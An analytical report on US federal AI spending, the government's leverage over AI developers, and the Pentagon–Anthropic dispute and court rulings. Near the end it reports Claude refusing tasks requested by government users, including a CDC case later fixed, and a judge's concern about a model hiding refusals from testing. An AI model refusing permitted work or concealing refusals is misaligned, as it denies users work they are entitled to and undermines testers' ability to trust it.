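Congress is working on another stopgap spending bill to replace the one that expires on December 11. As of November 30, the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to International Business Times' *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, expects a continuing resolution "until sometime in February or March" (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House has asked for exceptions to the stopgap's terms, known as anomalies, including $5 billion for Golden Dome and more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes. Press accounts of the list also mention munitions, firefighting, a Moon programme and rules on hemp, but not AI data centres.

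Without such an exception, the AI programme would probably get nothing while the stopgap lasts. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns that a full-year stopgap, which would run to the end of September 2027, has become more likely. Pentagon officials have said they may have to defer some of what they wanted from reconciliation until fiscal 2028. If the data centres are among those items, new money could not arrive before October 2027. By then the four hyperscalers will have spent most of what they plan for next year.

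### Civilian money

Civilian agencies spend much less. The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI research. Its first large funding announcement, that December, totaled about $320 million. The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science, says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI. In recent years, agencies have reported total federal spending on AI research of a few billion dollars a year. These totals depend on what each agency counts as AI.

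In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress set up, recommended raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators endorsed the same figure in 2024. Congress has appropriated far less. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut but added little for AI.

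Grants of this size matter to the universities that depend on them, but hardly to OpenAI or Google.

### Three weeks of private spending

At the midpoint of their forecasts, the four hyperscalers will spend about $730 billion in 2026. The $46 billion request is 6% of that, or a little over three weeks of their spending.

The request could be a larger share of the companies' AI spending, because their figure also includes spending on other things and in other countries. If only two-thirds of it were for AI, the request would equal about 9% of their AI spending. The share could also be smaller, because the Pentagon usually has three years to obligate procurement money. It might spend $15 billion a year, which is 2% of the companies' total. The companies will also spend more next year, while the government may ask for such a sum only once.

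The $46 billion request would pay for less than one gigawatt of capacity. OpenAI's campus in Ohio is estimated to cost $500 billion or more for 8 gigawatts, including the equipment inside, which is at least $62 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the request would buy about three-quarters of a gigawatt, less than a tenth of the campus. Even at $50 billion per gigawatt, it would buy 0.9 gigawatts. The Pentagon would probably get less, because it wants hardened buildings, several sites, some of them overseas, and portable units that cost more for the same computing power.

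### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Advocates of a national AI project often invoke the two largest federal technology programmes of the twentieth century, the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb and the Apollo Moon landings. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service compared their costs in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Each took about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in its most expensive year. Apollo took a larger share of federal spending, 2.2% in its peak year compared with 1% for the Manhattan Project.

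American GDP is now roughly $32 trillion, so 0.4% is about $128 billion. That is nearly three times the AI infrastructure request, but less than a fifth of what the four companies plan to spend this year. Their planned spending equals about 2.3% of GDP, although part of it goes abroad.

The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 prices, or somewhere above $30 billion today. The Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure is larger than that. It is ambitious by the standards of past programmes and looks small only because private companies are spending so much more.

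| Sum | Billions of dollars | Time the four hyperscalers need to spend as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Science Foundation's yearly AI funding | 0.7 | 8 hours |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure request | 46 | 3 weeks |
| Defence money in the House budget resolution | 60 | 4 weeks |
| A year at the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's peak share of GDP | about 128 | 9 weeks |
| Pentagon's whole reconciliation request | 350 | 25 weeks |
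| Weapons procurement and research in the Senate committee's bill | 489 | 35 weeks |
| Pentagon's whole request | 1,450 | about 2 years |

The federal government could spend much more in a war. The White House compares its planned increase in military spending with the years just before the Second World War and says that it exceeds Ronald Reagan's build-up. Those comparisons concern the size of the increase. Total spending of $1.5 trillion would be a little under 5% of GDP, while defence took about 6% at the height of the Reagan build-up and well over a third in 1944 and 1945. A third of today's GDP would be more than $10 trillion a year. No one proposes spending that much on AI, but the wartime figures show that the American economy can bear a much larger public effort when enough people believe it necessary.

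*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a 2025 paper by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a national AI project could train a model by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The estimate assumes funding on the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo programmes and the pooling of the country's private computing power. Private companies now spend several times that amount, while Congress has not funded even the $46 billion. Pooling private computing power would now matter far more to such a project than public money, and Congress cannot achieve that through an appropriation unless the owners agree.

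### Is the limit economic or political?

Most of the evidence suggests that politics limits how much the federal government could spend on AI. Congress provided about $150 billion for defence through reconciliation in 2025, when Republicans agreed on it. The Senate committee's bill would provide $489 billion for weapons procurement and military research in one year, equal to two-thirds of the hyperscalers' planned capital spending. The government could afford large data centres if legislators ranked them above ships and missiles.

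The request also failed for reasons that had little to do with AI. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the House defence spending panel, objected that military spending was growing at the expense of education. Some Democrats want to cut off money for the war in Iran. Republican appropriators disliked a procedure that moved decisions away from their committees. The United States Studies Centre describes lawmakers of both parties as increasingly aware of the challenge to Congress's control of the budget. The reporting gives no sign that Congress rejected the AI infrastructure after debating its merits. Senators might have kept some of the data centres if the Pentagon had put them in its discretionary request.

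Still, $46 billion is a lot to ask of Congress for any single purpose. After a technical failure halted flights across the country in November, the administration requested $50.1 billion to rebuild air traffic control. Members of both parties were sceptical, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, although the problem was urgent and visible to travellers. *The Topline* also notes that the shutdown of December 2018 began over $5.7 billion for a border wall. Even an emergency does not always persuade Congress to spend. The Pentagon is still waiting for the $67 billion it requested for operations against Iran.

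Economic limits also apply, but they are looser. The government already borrows close to $2 trillion a year, and another $128 billion would add 6 or 7% to that, which would be expensive but feasible. Supply is a harder constraint, as Amazon's more expensive memory chips and Microsoft's late deliveries suggest. If the government placed a large order in the same market, part of its money would go into higher prices, and some of the chips it received would otherwise have gone to cloud companies. Public spending could therefore change who owns the computing power faster than it could increase the total.

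The third step of the erosion argument, that no plausible appropriation could close the gap, still holds. An appropriation at Apollo's peak share of GDP would leave more than four-fifths of the gap open, and Congress is nowhere near passing one. A government with narrower aims would need far less. Three-quarters of a gigawatt of computing capacity would be enough to run sensitive models on its own machines, test other people's models and perhaps train some itself, and the obstacle to that is a shortfall of a few dozen votes in Congress.

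## What happened in earlier industries when private spending overtook public spending?

Private spending has overtaken federal spending before. In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies shipped, and in 1964 it paid for about two-thirds of the country's research and development. Its share of both later fell steeply. How much control the government kept over each field depended less on its share than on whether each side could replace the other and whether the government had some hold besides money. The erosion argument implies instead that its control should have shrunk along with its share.

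### Microchips

An integrated circuit puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first in 1958, without government funding. Private buyers were sceptical, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation history of the industry. IBM, then the chipmakers' largest private customer, left integrated circuits out of its new 360 computers. The government took the risk instead. NASA chose integrated circuits in 1962 for the computer that would guide Apollo to the Moon, and the Air Force soon did the same for its Minuteman II missile. Both paid high prices for the first batches, and their large orders gave manufacturers the practice they needed to cut costs.

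| Year | Government share of integrated circuits shipped | Shipped to the government, in millions of dollars | Shipped to all buyers, in millions of dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

Government purchases of integrated circuits grew almost thirtyfold in the six years to 1968, but the government's share still fell by nearly two-thirds. The figures for the first three years are estimates. The government's share of all semiconductors, including single transistors, was 48% in 1960, 25% in 1968, 6% in 1973 and 12% in 1977. Military and aerospace customers accounted for 10% of sales in 1979. That figure excludes chips that IBM and others made for their own use, so the military's share of total production was even smaller.

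While the military was the main customer, it shaped the technology. Early transistors used germanium, which fails at high temperatures. The military wanted devices that worked in heat and cold, and it paid about twice what private buyers did. Its orders were a major reason for the move to silicon. Even then, not every developer depended on military money. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 with the telephone system's money and, fearing that the military would classify it, told officials only a week before it told the public.

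By the 1970s chipmakers had little reason to accept military requirements. The Pentagon wanted chips that could survive radiation, pass strict reliability tests and stay in production for as long as a weapon was in service, and the size of its orders was hard to predict. Makers of computers, calculators and cars bought far more and asked for less. Chipmakers designed for these customers, and the chips in American weapons fell behind the best on the market. The Pentagon's falling share of the market only partly explains this lag, because a customer with a tenth of the market that wanted the same product as everyone else would have received the latest chips.

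The Pentagon tried to regain its influence by funding chip development. In 1979 it began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme, and in 1980 it chose nine contractors for preliminary studies. The first phase aimed for a fivefold improvement on the best laboratory chips then available, and the second for a twentyfold improvement on the first. The department preferred to hire defence electronics companies, often paired with a chipmaker, because it thought they would be more likely to put the new chips into weapons. The programme's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion by 1988.

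All six contractors in the first phase delivered working systems, though only IBM, which had the most modest goals, kept to the original schedule. GAO (1985), Congress's auditor, also found technical progress, along with significant delays and extra costs from a widening scope. Getting the chips into weapons was harder, and by 1988 only one system, the F-111D jet, was receiving them. The contractors blamed weapons managers, who did not want to risk an untried and expensive part. GAO had advised the Pentagon not to approve another $62.2 million in subsidies for fitting the chips into weapons, but the Pentagon disagreed and the advice had no effect.

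The VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), its final account, calls the ten-year programme a success and describes the technology as steadily reaching weapons and commercial industry. Slomovic was less sure in 1988. Companies outside the programme were developing similar chips with their own money, so some of the progress would probably have come anyway.

The conditions attached to the VHSIC money offer the more useful lesson for AI. The Pentagon wanted to spread the technology among defence contractors but keep it out of commercial products, for fear that the Soviet Union would copy it. The companies, which had put in about $300 million of their own, wanted to sell the results to everyone while keeping the technology from rivals. Intel refused to take part from the start, and others stayed away because they disliked the specialised designs and the possible security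 restrictions. IBM took the money and then combined the VHSIC work with its own proprietary technology, which the Pentagon could not make it share. This case largely supports the argument that private spending erodes the state's leverage. Chipmakers had a much bigger market elsewhere, so even a large federal programme could not attract the most important company or fully bind the ones that joined.

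The government kept some control by other means. Its security rules still determined who could use the technology it had paid for. In the late 1980s the government passed trade legislation to protect the industry from Japanese competition and put $100 million a year into Sematech, a research consortium to which chipmakers contributed $150 million a year. Sematech was meant to help the industry compete, and some officials worried that its products would not meet military specifications. Later the Pentagon narrowed its aim from choosing the material that the whole industry would use to securing a supply of chips. In 2004 it set up the Trusted Foundry Program with the National Security Agency to guarantee chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025).

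### Research and development

Federal funding for research and development lost its lead more slowly. It fell from a peak of 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), a brief from NCSES, the statistical centre of the National Science Foundation. Business funding rose from under 1% of GDP in the 1960s to 2.54% in 2024. In 2017 dollars, the federal government paid for $148 billion of the $792 billion spent nationally in 2024, a little under a fifth. The 2024 figures are estimates, based partly on what companies expected to spend.

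After inflation, though, federal funding nearly doubled over those sixty years. Its share fell because companies' spending grew much faster. The government also moved its money, as the yearly tables from NCSES make clear:

| Who did the federally funded work | 1964, in billions of 2017 dollars | 2024, in billions of 2017 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 44.6 | 28.3 |
| The government's own laboratories and research centres | 26.2 | 63.7 |
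| Universities and colleges | 6.1 | 45.6 |
| Others | 1.5 | 10.6 |

In 1964 the government paid for more of the research done inside companies than the companies did. By 2024 its payments to companies were less than a twentieth of what business spent on research. Part of that decline came from the government cutting its funding of company research by more than half between 1987 and 2000, as the Cold War ended. The erosion argument leaves out the possibility that a government can lose influence over companies because it stops paying them, even when it could afford to continue.

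The government still has strong leverage over recipients with few other sources of funding. It remains the largest funder of basic research, which is done without a particular use in mind. It paid for 40.6% of basic research in 2024, about $58.8 billion, and supported roughly 14% of graduate students in science, engineering and health, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. Some funding conditions also apply to research the government doesn't fund. An institution that takes any support for genetic-engineering research from the National Institutes of Health must follow the agency's safety guidelines in all such research, whoever pays for it. Following them is voluntary for a company that takes no such support.

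AI developers are mostly in the same position as that company. Federal money helps pay to train some of the people they hire and to develop some of the mathematics they use. This gives officials a say in what universities study, but little influence over what developers build.

### Rockets

SpaceX owes much of its early growth to the government. In December 2008, when the company was nearly out of money, NASA awarded it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. The government was still its largest customer in 2025, paying it about $4 billion, according to *How SpaceX Became Embedded in America's War Machine* (Hindustan Times, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal). Elon Musk had forecast revenue of about $15.5 billion for that year, so the government's share was probably about a quarter. By comparison, the funding threatened in the Medicaid case was over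 a tenth of a state's budget.

President Trump tested this hold on June 5, 2025, when he suggested ending Musk's government contracts during a quarrel over a tax and spending bill. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the capsule that takes NASA's astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned in a letter that month that ending the contracts at once could leave critical gaps in national security.

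Four days later the General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for a "scorecard" listing the value of each SpaceX contract and whether a competitor could do the work. White House and Pentagon officials concluded that most of the contracts were critical and could not be cut, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Firstpost says this was because the military, NASA and the spy agencies could not interrupt the work, and few or no other companies could have taken it over at that scale.

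The evidence is limited because the accounts rest on unnamed people, the government published no findings, and some contracts stayed under scrutiny. A White House official said that the review covered other large contractors too, according to Benzinga. But one of the people who described the review to Reuters said it was for "political ammunition", as relayed in Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*. If so, the officials had a strong reason to find contracts they could cancel, so the fact that they found few is more convincing.

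The scorecards recorded the value of a thing and the alternatives to it, which is almost exactly what Emerson's definition of dependence calls for, but they covered only the government's side. SpaceX would have felt the loss of $4 billion, but it had other customers for its launches and for Starlink, its satellite internet service. Novelly (2026) reports in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* that in November 2026, after Democrats won Congress and promised investigations, Musk wrote of the company's government contracts that he was "happy to cancel any that the government doesn't want". That was partly bravado, but nobody took up the offer.

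The government's dependence has not eased since the review. SpaceX made nearly 94% of American orbital launches in 2025 according to Novelly, or 85% according to Politico, probably because the two count launches differently. When the Space Force recently tried to book three satellite missions, SpaceX declined and no other company offered to take them, according to *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026). SpaceX is also retiring its Falcon 9 rocket for a larger one that many military satellites were not designed to fit. Among its rivals, booster problems grounded the Vulcan rocket of United Launch Alliance, which Boeing and Lockheed Martin own, and a Blue Origin rocket blew up in May on the company's only Florida launchpad. Earlier in the year, the Space Force had moved a navigation satellite from Vulcan to a Falcon 9, according to Space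 Systems Command's *USSF prioritizes GPS III capability delivery timeline*.

The government lost its leverage over SpaceX because its other suppliers fell behind. Private spending did not cause the loss in the way the erosion argument describes, since the government's payments to SpaceX were large and growing. The company won at least $10 billion in new federal contracts after May 2025, by the count of a left-leaning group that Novelly cites. Government money can still help if it goes to other suppliers. In November the Pentagon conditionally committed to lend $150 million to Rocket Lab, a smaller competitor, though officials expect to wait years for a real alternative.

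The government also has leverage over SpaceX that does not depend on payment, because the company needs federal land and permission to fly. In November 2025, SpaceX gained approval for up to 76 flights a year of its new rocket, Starship, from a military-owned launchpad near Cape Canaveral. Officials could have refused or allowed fewer flights, but the military hopes to use Starship, so a refusal would have hurt its own plans. When a government depends on a company, it will find it hard to use either payments or permits as leverage.

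### AI supercomputers

The closest equivalent to a procurement series for AI is data on who owns AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems around the world from 2019 to early 2025. It includes systems whose AI chips sat on one campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of the time. The data on chip numbers, owners and locations come from company announcements, lists of supercomputers and records of large training runs. The paper estimates each system's performance from its chips' advertised top speed.

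Companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. The performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company machines. Over six years, that difference increases the ratio of company to public performance about eightfold.

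The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is still broadly right, but they have little data on Google's own chips, which the company rarely publicises. Universities and national laboratories usually announce their machines, so the true private share could be higher, although secret government systems would lower it. The dataset also records who owns each machine, not who uses it, and an agency can rent a company's machine. No one seems to have updated the count since. The four hyperscalers' capital spending has roughly tripled since 2024, so the public share has almost certainly fallen further.

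This fall is weaker evidence about control than the chip series. The big public machines of the late 2010s mainly served scientific research, and developers did not depend on them to train commercial models. The government's computers therefore gave it little leverage over developers in 2019, even though it and the universities owned most of the capacity in the count. Ownership matters more for the government's own independence, because an agency with few machines has to rent from the companies it may want to regulate. Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main constraint on further growth. They project that the leading system in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, slightly more than OpenAI plans to lease in Ohio, and no developer can get that much power without dealing with public authorities.

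### Is AI moving faster?

The government's share of the integrated circuit market fell by 63 percentage points in six years, faster than the public share of AI supercomputers, which fell by roughly 40 points over a similar period. The government's share of research and development fell more slowly, by about 48 points in sixty years.

AI differs more in size. The integrated circuit market was worth about 0.03% of GDP in 1968, while the four hyperscalers' capital spending this year is about 2.3% of GDP. In the 1960s the Pentagon could have kept outbidding private buyers for chips. To outbid private buyers now, Congress would have to fund a program larger than Apollo.

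The government also has less time. The Pentagon began VHSIC twelve years after its share of the integrated circuit market fell below half. Nine years after the program began, it had the chips in one type of aircraft. Leading AI supercomputers double in performance every nine months, a pace that would increase performance roughly 4,000-fold over nine years. Chips improved quickly in the 1970s too. Slomovic estimates that components per chip doubled every year, which is one reason VHSIC struggled to keep ahead. SpaceX took about two decades to become indispensable. The Pentagon was already trying to remove Anthropic from its systems less than three years after the company first released Claude.

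In other ways, the government is in a better position with AI than it was in earlier industries. The military needed chips that no one else wanted, but it can use much the same AI models as a bank or a law firm, so being a small customer doesn't have to mean getting an inferior product. Its dispute with Anthropic was about the terms of use. The government also has more suppliers to choose from than it has in rocketry. As the main buyer of chips in the 1960s, it insisted on a second source for important ones, which spread know-how among manufacturers. It has not had to do this for AI, because several companies built frontier models on their own.

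## Can the government gain control as a customer?

A buyer with several suppliers can bargain harder because it can switch between them. A government that buys AI models can try to use this bargaining power to control developers. It can write conditions into contracts, or buy so much that a developer could not afford to lose its business. It can also threaten to stop buying from a developer, and perhaps to bar its other suppliers from buying from that developer too.

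Conditions in government contracts usually cover only what the government buys. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A developer can accept such a clause without changing its product for other customers by making a separate version for the government. Since March 2025 Anthropic has had a separate group of models for national-security agencies, called Claude Gov, which has fewer restrictions than the commercial Claude. Conditions also affect other customers when a company sells everyone the same product, as chipmakers did after military orders helped push them from germanium to silicon.

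Defence contractors depend on the government far more than AI developers do. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, gets about 70% of its sales from the US government, according to its annual reports. Much of the rest comes from foreign governments that need Washington's approval to buy. If the Pentagon wants a different aircraft, Lockheed Martin has few other buyers for the one it makes. An AI developer that loses a Pentagon contract can keep selling much the same model to companies and the public.

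### The government's share of developers' revenue

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that allowed it to spend up to $200 million with each. OpenAI's agreement covered administration, health care, purchasing data and cyber defence, according to thomaster's Substack essay *The State–AI Merger*.

Anthropic's agreement was for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $14 billion. The agreement came to 0.7% of that, close to the share of its budget that South Dakota stood to lose in the drinking-age case and far below the 10% at stake in the Medicaid case. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the agreement was worth about 0.15% of annual revenue.

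The true share is higher, because some government money reaches Anthropic through other companies. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Other defence contractors use Claude in their own work.

A much larger sum would give the government more leverage as a customer. The $46 billion request equals only 6% of the hyperscalers' planned capital spending this year, but developers' revenue is much smaller than that spending. In late September, Axios cited unnamed people who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Adding Anthropic's $65 billion brings the total to about $135 billion.

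| Government spending in a year | Compared with | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.1 billion, Anthropic's agreement at its ceiling | Anthropic's run rate in February 2026, $14 billion (unaudited) | 0.7% |
| $0.1 billion, the same agreement | Anthropic's run rate at the end of July, over $65 billion (unaudited, one source) | 0.15% |
| $46 billion | Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined run rates, about $135 billion (unaudited, unnamed sources) | 34% |

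OpenAI's figure is the least certain. Press reports in mid-August put it only a little above $40 billion, and a rise of $30 billion in six weeks would be extraordinary. Using the lower figure, $46 billion would equal 44% of the combined total. The two companies may also count sales made through cloud partners differently.

If the government spent $46 billion a year on these companies' services on top of their existing sales, their combined revenue would rise to about $181 billion, a quarter of it from the government. Losing a quarter of its revenue would badly hurt a developer, especially one with 20 years of rent to pay. By then, though, the government would rely on the services it was buying, so a threat to stop paying would be harder to carry out, as it was with SpaceX.

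Nobody has proposed spending that much on developers' services every year. At July's run rate, the government would have to spend about $7 billion a year to account for a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, which is more than the Pentagon set aside last year for nine AI firms combined. To match its 70% share of Lockheed Martin's revenue, it would have to spend about $150 billion a year. These thresholds rise as private sales grow, and Anthropic's run rate more than quadrupled in under six months. The erosion argument therefore has some force here, but the cause is private customers' spending on AI services, not investors' spending on data centres.

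### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The government tested its power as a customer in its dispute with Anthropic. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

The Pentagon and Anthropic got on well until the autumn of 2025. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Its usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits on Claude Gov were only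 contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two.

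Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months trading draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

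In this negotiation the seller set conditions on the buyer, and the Pentagon objected to that as much as to the conditions themselves. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations when it keeps control over lawful uses of a product that a mission depends on.

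An incident early in the year increased this worry. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned, in a conversation with a software vendor, the use of Claude in a military operation. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, identifies the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, based on press reports that Anthropic gave the court. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

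On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the military's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

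### The orders to stop using Claude

The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others that already relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

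On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under two different laws. The first, a 2010 law known as section 3252, concerns sabotage of national-security systems by an "adversary". The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" certain technology products. The Pentagon then ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

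On March 4, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

| Measure | Whom it barred from using or dealing with Anthropic | Position in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order, February 27 | Every federal agency | A federal judge has blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | Every military contractor, in all its business | The same judge found it unlawful |
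| Designation under the 2010 law, March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors, on national-security systems | The same judge set it aside |
| Designation under the 2018 law, March 3 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | In force; an appeals court has upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The ruling in San Francisco

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two laws must be filed in different places. On March 26, Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

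She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, in breach of the First Amendment. The restrictions had stood for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Officials raised that concern only after the dispute reached the press, and they announced the punishment a day after Amodei's public refusal. The whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had acted, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it could not reach or alter a model once the military had installed it. The government then dropped its claim about disabling Claude and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

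Judge Lin also distinguished the government's role as a customer from its role as sovereign. Courts give officials more freedom to act on what employees and contractors say when the government is managing its own workforce and contracts. She held that this leniency does not cover a ban on private companies' dealings with each other, and government lawyers conceded that it applies only to keeping or ending contracts. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could choose another supplier and did not have to buy Claude, but the 2010 law gave it no authority to order what she called a "secondary boycott" by its contractors. A government lawyer had already said at a July hearing that the boycott was no longer part of the case, according to notes posted by Lawfare, a legal-affairs site.

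She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or no action at all.

### The ruling in Washington

In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

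In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the word "manipulate". He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, even though it does so openly and with what he called "noble intentions". He held that the 2018 law concerns what a supplier does, regardless of its reasons.

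Katsas also cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks that government users requested. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a system that would "fail to engage" when needed (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He disagreed with Judge Lin on free speech, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI policy. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

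The two rulings are compatible because the laws differ. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions about the 2010 law, which requires an adversary. The judges were also answering partly different questions about the technology. Anthropic cannot change a model already in use, but it decides how to train the next one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the appeals court thought this influence was sufficient. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, so the remaining risk depends on how well those tests would find a hidden refusal.

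Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the 2018 law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds limits into its product. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower law.

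Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, warning that developers would stop adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to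 agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What exclusion cost Anthropic

The direct loss was small, and it is unclear when the contract ended. The Clearinghouse writes that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers told Judge Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place.

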